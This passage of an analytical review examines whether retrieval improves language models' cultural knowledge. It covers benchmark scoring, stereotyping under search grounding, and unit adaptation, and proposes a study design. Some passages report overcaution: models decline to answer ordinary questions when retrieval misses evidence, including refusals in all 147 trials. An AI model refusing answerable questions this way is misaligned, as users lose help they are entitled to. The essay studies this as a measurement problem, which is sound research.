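| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.31 | 50.64 | 57.14 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.78 | 51.40 | 52.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.35 | 53.25 | 51.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.58 | 52.22 | 56.37 |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.51 | 50.61 | 59.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.84 | 27.28 | 26.75 |

The scoring exaggerates the fall from the first column to the others. If a model got each of the four medium judgements right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 52% of the time. GPT-5.2's score of 53% is therefore compatible with fairly good individual judgements.

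The hard scores are not percentages of correct answers either. For a strict norm, advice that follows it earns 1 point, advice that leaves the matter open loses 0.5, and advice that breaks it loses 1. GPT-5.2's advice followed strict norms 66.0% of the time, left them open 33.5% of the time and broke them 0.5% of the time, so its score for these norms is about

100 × (0.660 − 0.5 × 0.335 − 0.005) = 49

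Nearly all the lost points came from norms that the advice didn't clearly address. The researchers see this as excessive caution, which may be true of vague answers. But good advice to the Afghan man about greeting his cousin could leave out winking, and it would probably lose points for the omission.

The differences between countries are harder to explain away. For the first five models in the table, the hard scores for the best and worst countries were 72 to 83 points apart, or 36 to 41 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Some countries had only about 50 questions, which makes the extremes less reliable. Larger models scored higher on average, but the gaps didn't shrink with model size.

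To separate knowing a norm from applying it, the researchers asked each model whether every norm was true and whether its opposite was false. Models did better on the medium questions when they knew most of the relevant norms. But GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the leading models in this comparison, knew the fewest norms. It may have been better at applying the norms it knew, or at answering correctly when it didn't know the relevant ones. In one question about Nepal, a businessperson asks for a lower price after both sides have agreed on one. Claude Sonnet 4 judged this inappropriate mostly from general ideas about good faith and respect, which happened to match the Nepali norm.

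The researchers also tested the models with all three norms in the prompt. Every model became more accurate on the medium questions, but the leading models kept roughly the same ranking. The researchers conclude that using the knowledge is now the main bottleneck. That is plausible when a model must apply several norms at once, but the results from Arif and colleagues suggest that a single norm is much easier to apply.

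Multiple-choice scores can still be a poor guide to what a model can write. On the Igbo test by Uzor and colleagues, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open-ended answers. Strict scoring could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it. The gap may reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure to apply it, since a model can recognize the right option without knowing enough to explain it.

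### Inferring a user's culture and ignoring it

Models sometimes fail even when they surely have the relevant knowledge. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models use units of measurement that suit the user. Units make a good test because, unlike most customs, they are largely standardized within a country.

The researchers wrote 4,992 short English conversations with users from ten countries. The main test used the 3,672 about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. In one, the user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French shop, and asks what temperature it shows in a picture. The model should answer 40 °C for a French user and 104 °F for an American. The prompt included clues to the user's country and an instruction to suit the answer to the user, but it didn't include the country's units or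 an instruction to work out the country first.

When asked directly, the best models of each family could identify the country about 80% of the time from one clue, and almost always from two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added. Without any clues, roughly 30% to 60% of their answers had the right unit, because most of the countries use the metric system and the models tended to use it too. For prices they tended to use dollars, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always did when it had no clues.

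The gap narrowed for most models when the user said which country they came from. It largely closed for the larger models when the prompt told them to infer the user's background before answering. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-31B then did almost as well at choosing units as at identifying the country. Smaller models still had a gap. Miao and colleagues conclude that the models have both pieces of knowledge but don't connect them unless they reason about it.

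The remedy therefore takes little effort in this case and doesn't involve retrieval. A document about French units would add little, since the model's training already covers them. A retrieval system could make the same mistake earlier, however, if it leaves the inferred country out of the search query, and it may then retrieve passages that suit somebody else. Miao and colleagues chose units partly because they are fairly safe to adapt. A customer of a French shop may not be French, but wrongly assuming a temperature scale does less harm than wrongly assuming a religion or a view of marriage.

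### Search results and stereotypes

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested for stereotyping with about 4,600 questions that have no good answer. One describes a person as "a fighter" and asks whether they are Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The model can answer "?" if it is unsure, and only that response counts as correct. Gemini without documents did best of the systems tested. With search grounding, it chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often.

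The researchers think web pages can make a stereotype look like a fact. A search for which nationality is "a fighter" tends to find pages that describe a nationality that way. Joren and colleagues found that retrieved text of almost any kind makes models less willing to abstain, which is another possible cause. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini still did relatively well with the knowledge base, which contained thousands of stereotypes.

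Labelling may explain the difference. Every SeeGULL entry begins by labelling its content a stereotype, which could make the model less likely to rely on it, whereas a web page may present the same claim as an observation. The study can't confirm this because Google's service also generated its own queries and prompts.

Retrieval can also reduce stereotyping. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave Llama-3-8B passages from Wikipedia articles or general web pages. Its bias score for nationality, where lower is better, fell from 3.02 without documents to 2.42 with the Wikipedia passages and 2.70 with the web pages. Nine of the ten kinds of bias they measured fell, while bias about social and economic status rose. They suggest that varied passages dilute the model's usual associations. They may have found a decrease rather than an increase because their collections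 were not search results for a stereotype.

Their result also changed when they asked the model to reason step by step. The nationality score was then 3.59 without documents, 3.97 with Wikipedia passages and 4.81 with web pages. The finding may not carry over to current systems, because Llama-3-8B is an old model without special training in reasoning and they ran each experiment only once. But Parihar and Cheng found that the same reasoning made the model more accurate, which is still a reason to check for stereotypes separately from accuracy.

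### From facts to stories

In the last part of their study, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether retrieval makes a model's writing more convincing to people from the culture. They turned five BLEnD questions and five NormAd questions into story requests. For example, a question about the drinks served at weddings became a request for a story about people drinking. Pairing each of the ten prompts with each of ten countries gave 100 country-prompt pairs.

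Gemini wrote stories for each pair without documents, with the filtered knowledge base and with search. Nine people from each culture read one story from each system for each of the ten prompts, without knowing which system had written it. They rated how culturally informed each story was from 0 to 4, giving 2,700 ratings.

The method had no significant effect on the ratings (F = .18, p = .827), and its effect did not differ significantly between countries (F = .84, p = .651). The researchers calculated that the study had at least a 99.8% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.2, which is between small and medium by the usual convention, but it could still have missed a smaller one.

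They attribute the contrast with the multiple-choice results to the difference between knowing facts about a culture and cultural fluency. A writer could know every dish on an Ethiopian table and still get wrong who serves whom, what people take for granted and what would embarrass a guest. On this view, retrieval adds facts but does little for fluency.

The distinction is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. With search, Gemini sometimes summarized the topic instead of writing the story the user had asked for. Raters gave these summaries low scores, which lowered the average for search. The actual stories may therefore have been better than those written without documents, but the researchers give no average that excludes the summaries. Because users would have received the summaries too, the result is a fair measure of that product in 2025, but a much less reliable measure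 of whether facts improve a story.

The researchers mention no problem with summaries in the knowledge base, so the summaries don't explain why it failed to help. But its coverage was poor, and many of its entries were only names of dishes or places. Neither system therefore cleanly tests what a model can write when it has good information about the situation.

The published examples suggest a more specific problem, which is that retrieval changes some details of a story but leaves the rest much the same. One prompt asks for a story in Mexico in which people of different ages eat together and behave properly. The version without documents has *mole poblano* and tequila. The knowledge-base version adds *carne asada*, *pico de gallo* and a guessing game, while the search version has *pozole* and *enchiladas verdes*. The three stories are otherwise very similar, each with a sunset, a warm grandmother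 and characters called Miguel and Sofia.

The NormAd question behind this prompt is about a young guest who starts eating before everyone else. None of the three stories mentions who starts first. In the search version, the children listen to their elders, but none of the plots depends on a rule of behaviour. The extra facts changed the dishes in the story but not the social situation. A search for this prompt would need to return an account of how such a meal unfolds as well as a list of Mexican dishes.

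Tonga and colleagues had more success with material of that kind. Retrieving paths of linked actions improved the ratings of stories, although their models were smaller and had more room to improve, and the raters judged relevance, not whether a local person could have written the story. Even so, the result suggests that the form of the evidence matters for writing. The low gains on the Hakka test's "creating" level are weak evidence on this point, because the models there only chose among finished answers.

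## How to tell whether retrieval repairs a gap or hides it

When a model scores higher with retrieved text than without it, retrieval may have repaired the gap in its knowledge or only hidden it. Retrieval repairs the gap for a given use if the evidence leads the model to correct answers for every culture the system serves and every form of question its users ask. It hides the gap if the average score rises but the model still answers incorrectly wherever evidence is missing.

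### Splitting the score by evidence

As in the earlier estimate for Latin American questions, open-book accuracy combines the results for two groups:

open-book accuracy = s·u + (1 − s)·f

Here s is the share of questions for which the system has sufficient evidence, u is its accuracy on those questions, and f is its accuracy on the rest.

Take an invented example in which a model answers 45% of both groups correctly closed-book:

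| Questions | Share (%) | Closed-book (%) | Open-book (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sufficient evidence | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| Without it | 70 | 45 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 55 |

The overall score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, a gain of ten points. But on 70% of the questions, the system does five points worse than the same model without search. Suppose the model also scores 45% closed-book on a second country, and the search finds sufficient evidence for 80% of the questions about it. With the same u and f, accuracy there rises to 80%. Retrieval has improved both scores, but it has also created a 25-point gap between two countries that had the same closed-book score.

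The closed-book scores for each group matter too, because models often remember easy-to-find facts well. If a model answered 85% of the well-documented questions correctly closed-book and 90% open-book, the evidence would have added only five points.

Retrieval sometimes lowers accuracy on questions for which it finds no relevant evidence. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that scored 83.7% closed-book and about six points less when given retrieved passages and told to answer only from them. The losses came from questions where the search had missed the relevant evidence. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" closed-book and "Not enough information" with the passages. When every passage was true but off topic, it declined to answer in all 147 trials. The instruction probably caused much of the loss, since the closed-book prompt couldn't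 include it.

*MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a system for research groups, reports that all three models it tested did worse with five retrieved documents than with none. One model gave no final answer to 162 of 199 queries and scored 10.1%, so it answered about 20 of the remaining 37 correctly.

These models have a low f mainly because they decline to answer, so studies should report correct, wrong and declined answers separately. A partial passage sometimes helps, so f can also exceed the closed-book score. Joren and colleagues found that some correct answers given without sufficient evidence were to yes-or-no questions or to questions with only two candidates, such as which of two bands has more members.

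Measuring s requires judging whether the retrieved text is sufficient. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for this, and it matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking only whether the text contained the reference answer worked 81% of the time. Those cases came from general tests, so native speakers should check a sample of the labels when the questions are cultural. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) points out that an automatic scorer may also learn to rely on any other difference between the sufficient and insufficient passages in a test.

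*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) lists the statements each answer had to contain, then records whether a retrieved passage supported each statement and whether the model cited that passage. Answers were most complete when the model cited the supporting passage, and less complete when it did not cite it or the search had not found one. Recording the same information for cultural questions would distinguish failures to find evidence from failures to use it.

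### Separating evidence from hints

A high u doesn't prove that the evidence supplied the answer. A passage can also help by revealing which country the question is about or by ruling out options, as probably happened with the Ethiopian Coffee question. Researchers can test for this by replacing the evidence with text that lacks the answer.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RAVENEA*, did this with pictures from China, India, Indonesia, Korea, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia and Spain. The models answered multiple-choice questions about some pictures and wrote captions for others. A search tool trained on human relevance ratings chose one Wikipedia article for each picture, and the prompt included its first 256 words. The top article was relevant 72% of the time. For comparison, the researchers tried strings of random letters and articles about countries outside the test. The averages for 12 models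 were:

| Text added to the prompt | Picture questions correct (%) | Captions naming the country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 54.4 |
| Random characters | 62.3 | 51.2 |
| Articles about unrelated cultures | 60.6 | 48.8 |
| Articles chosen by the search tool | 71.2 | 67.7 |

Random characters and unrelated articles both lowered the scores, so the gain didn't come from a longer prompt. On picture questions, retrieval raised the score by 5.2 points compared with using no documents, which is the gain a user would notice. The 10.6-point lead over unrelated articles also includes the harm those articles did. The prompt may have increased that harm, since it included an instruction to use the culture shared by the picture and the document even when they shared none.

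The experiment shows that relevant articles help, but not whether the models used the facts in them. An unrelated article lacks the answer and also points to the wrong country, so a relevant one may do better just by pointing to the right country. That was enough for the captions, which counted as successful if they named the country or its people. An article that begins with "Architecture of Nigeria" therefore supplies the answer. The caption test also seems small. The scores are consistent with 49 pictures, in which case each picture changes a model's score by two points.

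The change in accuracy also varied widely between models. Across the 17 models in the main comparison, average accuracy on picture questions rose from 67.1% to 73.3%. Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 37.8% to 69.4%, but LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 62.7% to 50.2%, and GPT-4.1 barely changed.

A hint without any facts can have a much larger effect. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, wrote 327 questions about Portugal, in Portuguese, that don't mention the country. One asks for the year of the republican revolution. Seven models answered them with and without an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture. Three of the models show the effect:

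| Model | No hint (%) | Hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 77.7 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 |

Gervásio is Llama with further training for European Portuguese. Without the hint, it beat Llama by 14 points, which Branco and colleagues take as a sign that their test can identify a model specialized in a culture. With the hint, however, Llama scored slightly higher. The further training may have made Gervásio more likely to assume that a question was about Portugal without teaching it many new facts about the country. The question writers were told to choose facts that differ across Portuguese-speaking countries, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right for Brazil.

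A search that returned almost any article about Portugal could produce much of the same gain. Researchers should therefore try adding the culture's name to the closed-book prompt before they attribute the gain to the retrieved documents. On 232 BLEnD-style questions, this hint added no more than 3 points for six of the seven models, presumably because those questions already name the country. On MSQA, just translating the question raised scores almost as much as searching the web.

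### Elimination in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. The usual correction for a question with k options is

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.17% on LatamQA closed-book and 93.38% with text passages. Corrected for guessing among four options, the scores are 46.9% and 91.2%. This raises the gain from 33 to 44 percentage points, but retrieval removes 83% of the errors with or without the correction.

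The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, so it doesn't account for elimination. Suppose a model knows none of the answers but can always rule out two of the four options. It will score 50%, and the formula will estimate that it knows a third of the answers. If it can rule out three, it will get full marks. Poulenard and colleagues acknowledge that a partly relevant fact may let a model discard the wrong options on LatamQA without giving the answer. Their search query also included all four options, so the search could return passages about the wrong ones.

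Myung and colleagues took the wrong options in BLEnD from the answers that people in other countries gave to the same question, so a model can eliminate them by knowing about those cultures. A model that recognizes the Korean, Spanish and American answers can choose the Ethiopian one without having seen it before. The score for a thinly covered culture therefore partly measures knowledge of well-covered ones.

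The format can even change which culture appears to have the gap. On the 2026 extension of BLEnD, Ousidhoum and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 without documents in both formats:

| Country | Multiple choice (%) | Short answers in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 99.2 | 57.0 |
| Ecuador | 99.2 | 61.2 |
| Australia | 90.3 | 72.0 |
| Morocco | 84.9 | 43.4 |

Bulgaria's score is 9 points above Australia's on multiple choice but 15 points below it on short answers. Guessing doesn't explain this reversal, because correcting for it would lower Bulgaria's 99.2% on multiple choice by only 0.3 points. Eliminating wrong options may not explain all of it either. The short answers had to match a reference answer, which is harder when the reference is a translation from Bulgarian. The multiple-choice set may also leave out questions that have no typical answer, as the original BLEnD did.

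The two formats agreed much better in 2024, when Myung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between countries' average scores on multiple choice and on short answers in English. Multiple choice may have become less informative as the best models approached full marks.

### Open answers and human graders

The Igbo study shows how much scores can drop when models must answer without options. Uzor and colleagues asked the same 59 questions in both formats, using three combinations of English and Igbo. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but a native-speaking linguist rated only 26.0% of its open answers fully correct. GPT-4o mini dropped further, from 87.0% to 2.3%, and correcting for guessing lowers its multiple-choice score only to 82.7%.

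Some of the wrong options may have been easy to discard. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources with the extended family before the nuclear family. One wrong option is that people must divide everything into equal individual portions and disregard family hierarchies. A model could reject this without any knowledge of the Igbo, because it is an unlikely message for a traditional proverb.

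The two formats have slightly different requirements because the open questions ask for an explanation of the cultural reasoning in two to four sentences. A model could know the right answer and still explain it badly. Only one person graded the answers, and that person gave each answer the same score for cultural accuracy as for depth. Uzor and colleagues argue that depth depends on accuracy, but the grader may have treated the two as one quality. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

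The study also tested whether a model could replace the human grader. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the other seven models' answers from 0 to 2:

| Quality | Human average | Gemini average | Identical scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1.494 | 1.580 | 90.9 |
| Cultural accuracy | 0.054 | 0.574 | 59.8 |

Gemini agreed well with the linguist about language, but its average score for cultural accuracy was more than ten times the linguist's. A grader like this could easily make a gap look repaired. If retrieved text makes answers more detailed, the grader may reward the detail whether or not it is right. Uzor and colleagues didn't test retrieval, and newer models may be better graders, but researchers should still check any automatic grader against local people's judgments before relying on it. Automatic grading can also underrate answers, as when exact matching scored a system's Persian answers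 18 points too low.

### Checking the answer key

All of these measurements also depend on the reference answers. Branco and colleagues argue that BLEnD's questions and answers tend towards touristic clichés because the questions ask for generalizations, such as what young people in Spain usually drink at nightclubs. Local people can reasonably disagree about the answers. BLEnD also reuses its questions for every country, which produces odd ones such as what the main Thanksgiving dish is in China. Uzor and colleagues object to similar questions about Thanksgiving and Halloween in Northern Nigeria.

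Clichés in the answer key would distort the measured effect of retrieval. A web search that found travel articles repeating those clichés could raise the score without making the answers any better for local people. With an accurate key, the same articles could lower the score.

BLEnD's design addresses part of this criticism. Myung and colleagues told question writers to avoid stereotypes, and people from each country supplied the answers. Annotators could mark a question as not applicable to their culture, and the multiple-choice part leaves out any question marked this way for even one country. The Thanksgiving question should therefore affect only the short-answer part.

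There is also evidence that the answer key isn't simply made up of clichés. Reviewers examined a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers and classed 48% of those about Ethiopia as stereotypical. For West Java, GPT-4 often answered questions about food with *seblak*, one of the region's best-known dishes, even when it was wrong. A key made up of clichés would have accepted more of these answers. The key is still limited, as Myung and colleagues acknowledge, because each question usually has only five annotators, who sometimes come from the same part of a country.

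Branco and colleagues' own test avoids some of these problems by requiring factual questions with a single answer. But nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote all the questions, and they were told to favour ones that chatbots get wrong. Several of the sample questions are about politics or football, so the test may measure little knowledge of everyday life.

A published answer key can also distort the results. Two teams in the 2026 competition scored 100% on the original BLEnD questions about China, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some models had been trained on the published answers. Retrieval would add little to such a model's already high closed-book score. A web search might also find the answer key. New or unpublished questions avoid both problems.

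### When missing knowledge may not matter

If the evidence is always available when someone asks, it may not matter that the model's weights lack the fact. In the formula, s is then 1, so f drops out and accuracy equals u. With current models, u can be very high, at least on simple material. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-5, scored close to 100% on an artificial test that required them to combine two facts from texts of up to a million characters. Cultural passages written for local readers will often be harder.

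*MAM-AI* (2026) makes a practical case for relying on retrieved evidence. It describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs a small model on the user's device. *MAM-AI* argues that leading models are the wrong test of retrieval because they have already learned most of the facts. The small model lacks many clinical details, but it gives a specific answer when the search finds the right passage and a vague one when it doesn't. Retrieval also lets a clinician check each claim against a guideline, which is useful even when the model could have answered from memory.

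Retrieval slightly lowered the average quality of MAM-AI's answers. The prompt fits only three passages, so the model may receive and repeat only part of a multi-step procedure.

Retrieval can work for cultural questions if it nearly always finds sufficient evidence for every culture served, and if the model can understand and apply that evidence. For example, if the model's accuracy is 95% with sufficient evidence (u) and 40% from memory (f), the system needs sufficient evidence for 91% of questions to reach 90% accuracy overall. It also has to detect when the evidence is insufficient, so that it can decline to answer or tell the user that the answer comes from memory.

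The system must also search for the right thing. This is easy when someone asks about a named dish. It is harder when the answer depends on an unstated norm, as in the sunscreen example, because a model that hasn't learned the norm is unlikely to look it up. A clinic can collect its guidelines in advance, but there is no official guide to household habits in Assam. The argument therefore works better for well-documented facts than for customs that people rarely write down.

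### What a convincing study would report

To show that retrieval has repaired a gap, a study should test the same model on the same questions under at least five conditions:

1. **Closed-book.** The model sees only the question, worded as a user would ask it.
2. **Closed-book with the culture named.** The improvement over the plain question shows the value of the hint.
3. **Related text without the answer.** The text is about the right culture and as long as the real evidence, so it shows how much context helps or distracts without the needed fact.
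4. **Ordinary search.** The model gets whatever the system actually finds.
5. **The source passage.** The model gets text known to contain the answer, which shows how well it would do if the search always succeeded.

The instructions about using memory should be the same throughout.

For every culture, the study should report s, u and f, and closed-book accuracy on the same two groups of questions. It should include well-covered cultures for comparison. A Latin American study, for example, should include Spain, where Karmim and colleagues found every model did better. Local people should write the questions without using the collection the system will search, and at least some should be open-ended. Several local graders should then mark a sample of the answers and check the reference answers.

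With 100 questions about a culture, a score of 45% has a standard error of about five points, which is as large as the loss in the invented example. Detecting a loss of that size reliably would probably take several hundred questions per culture.
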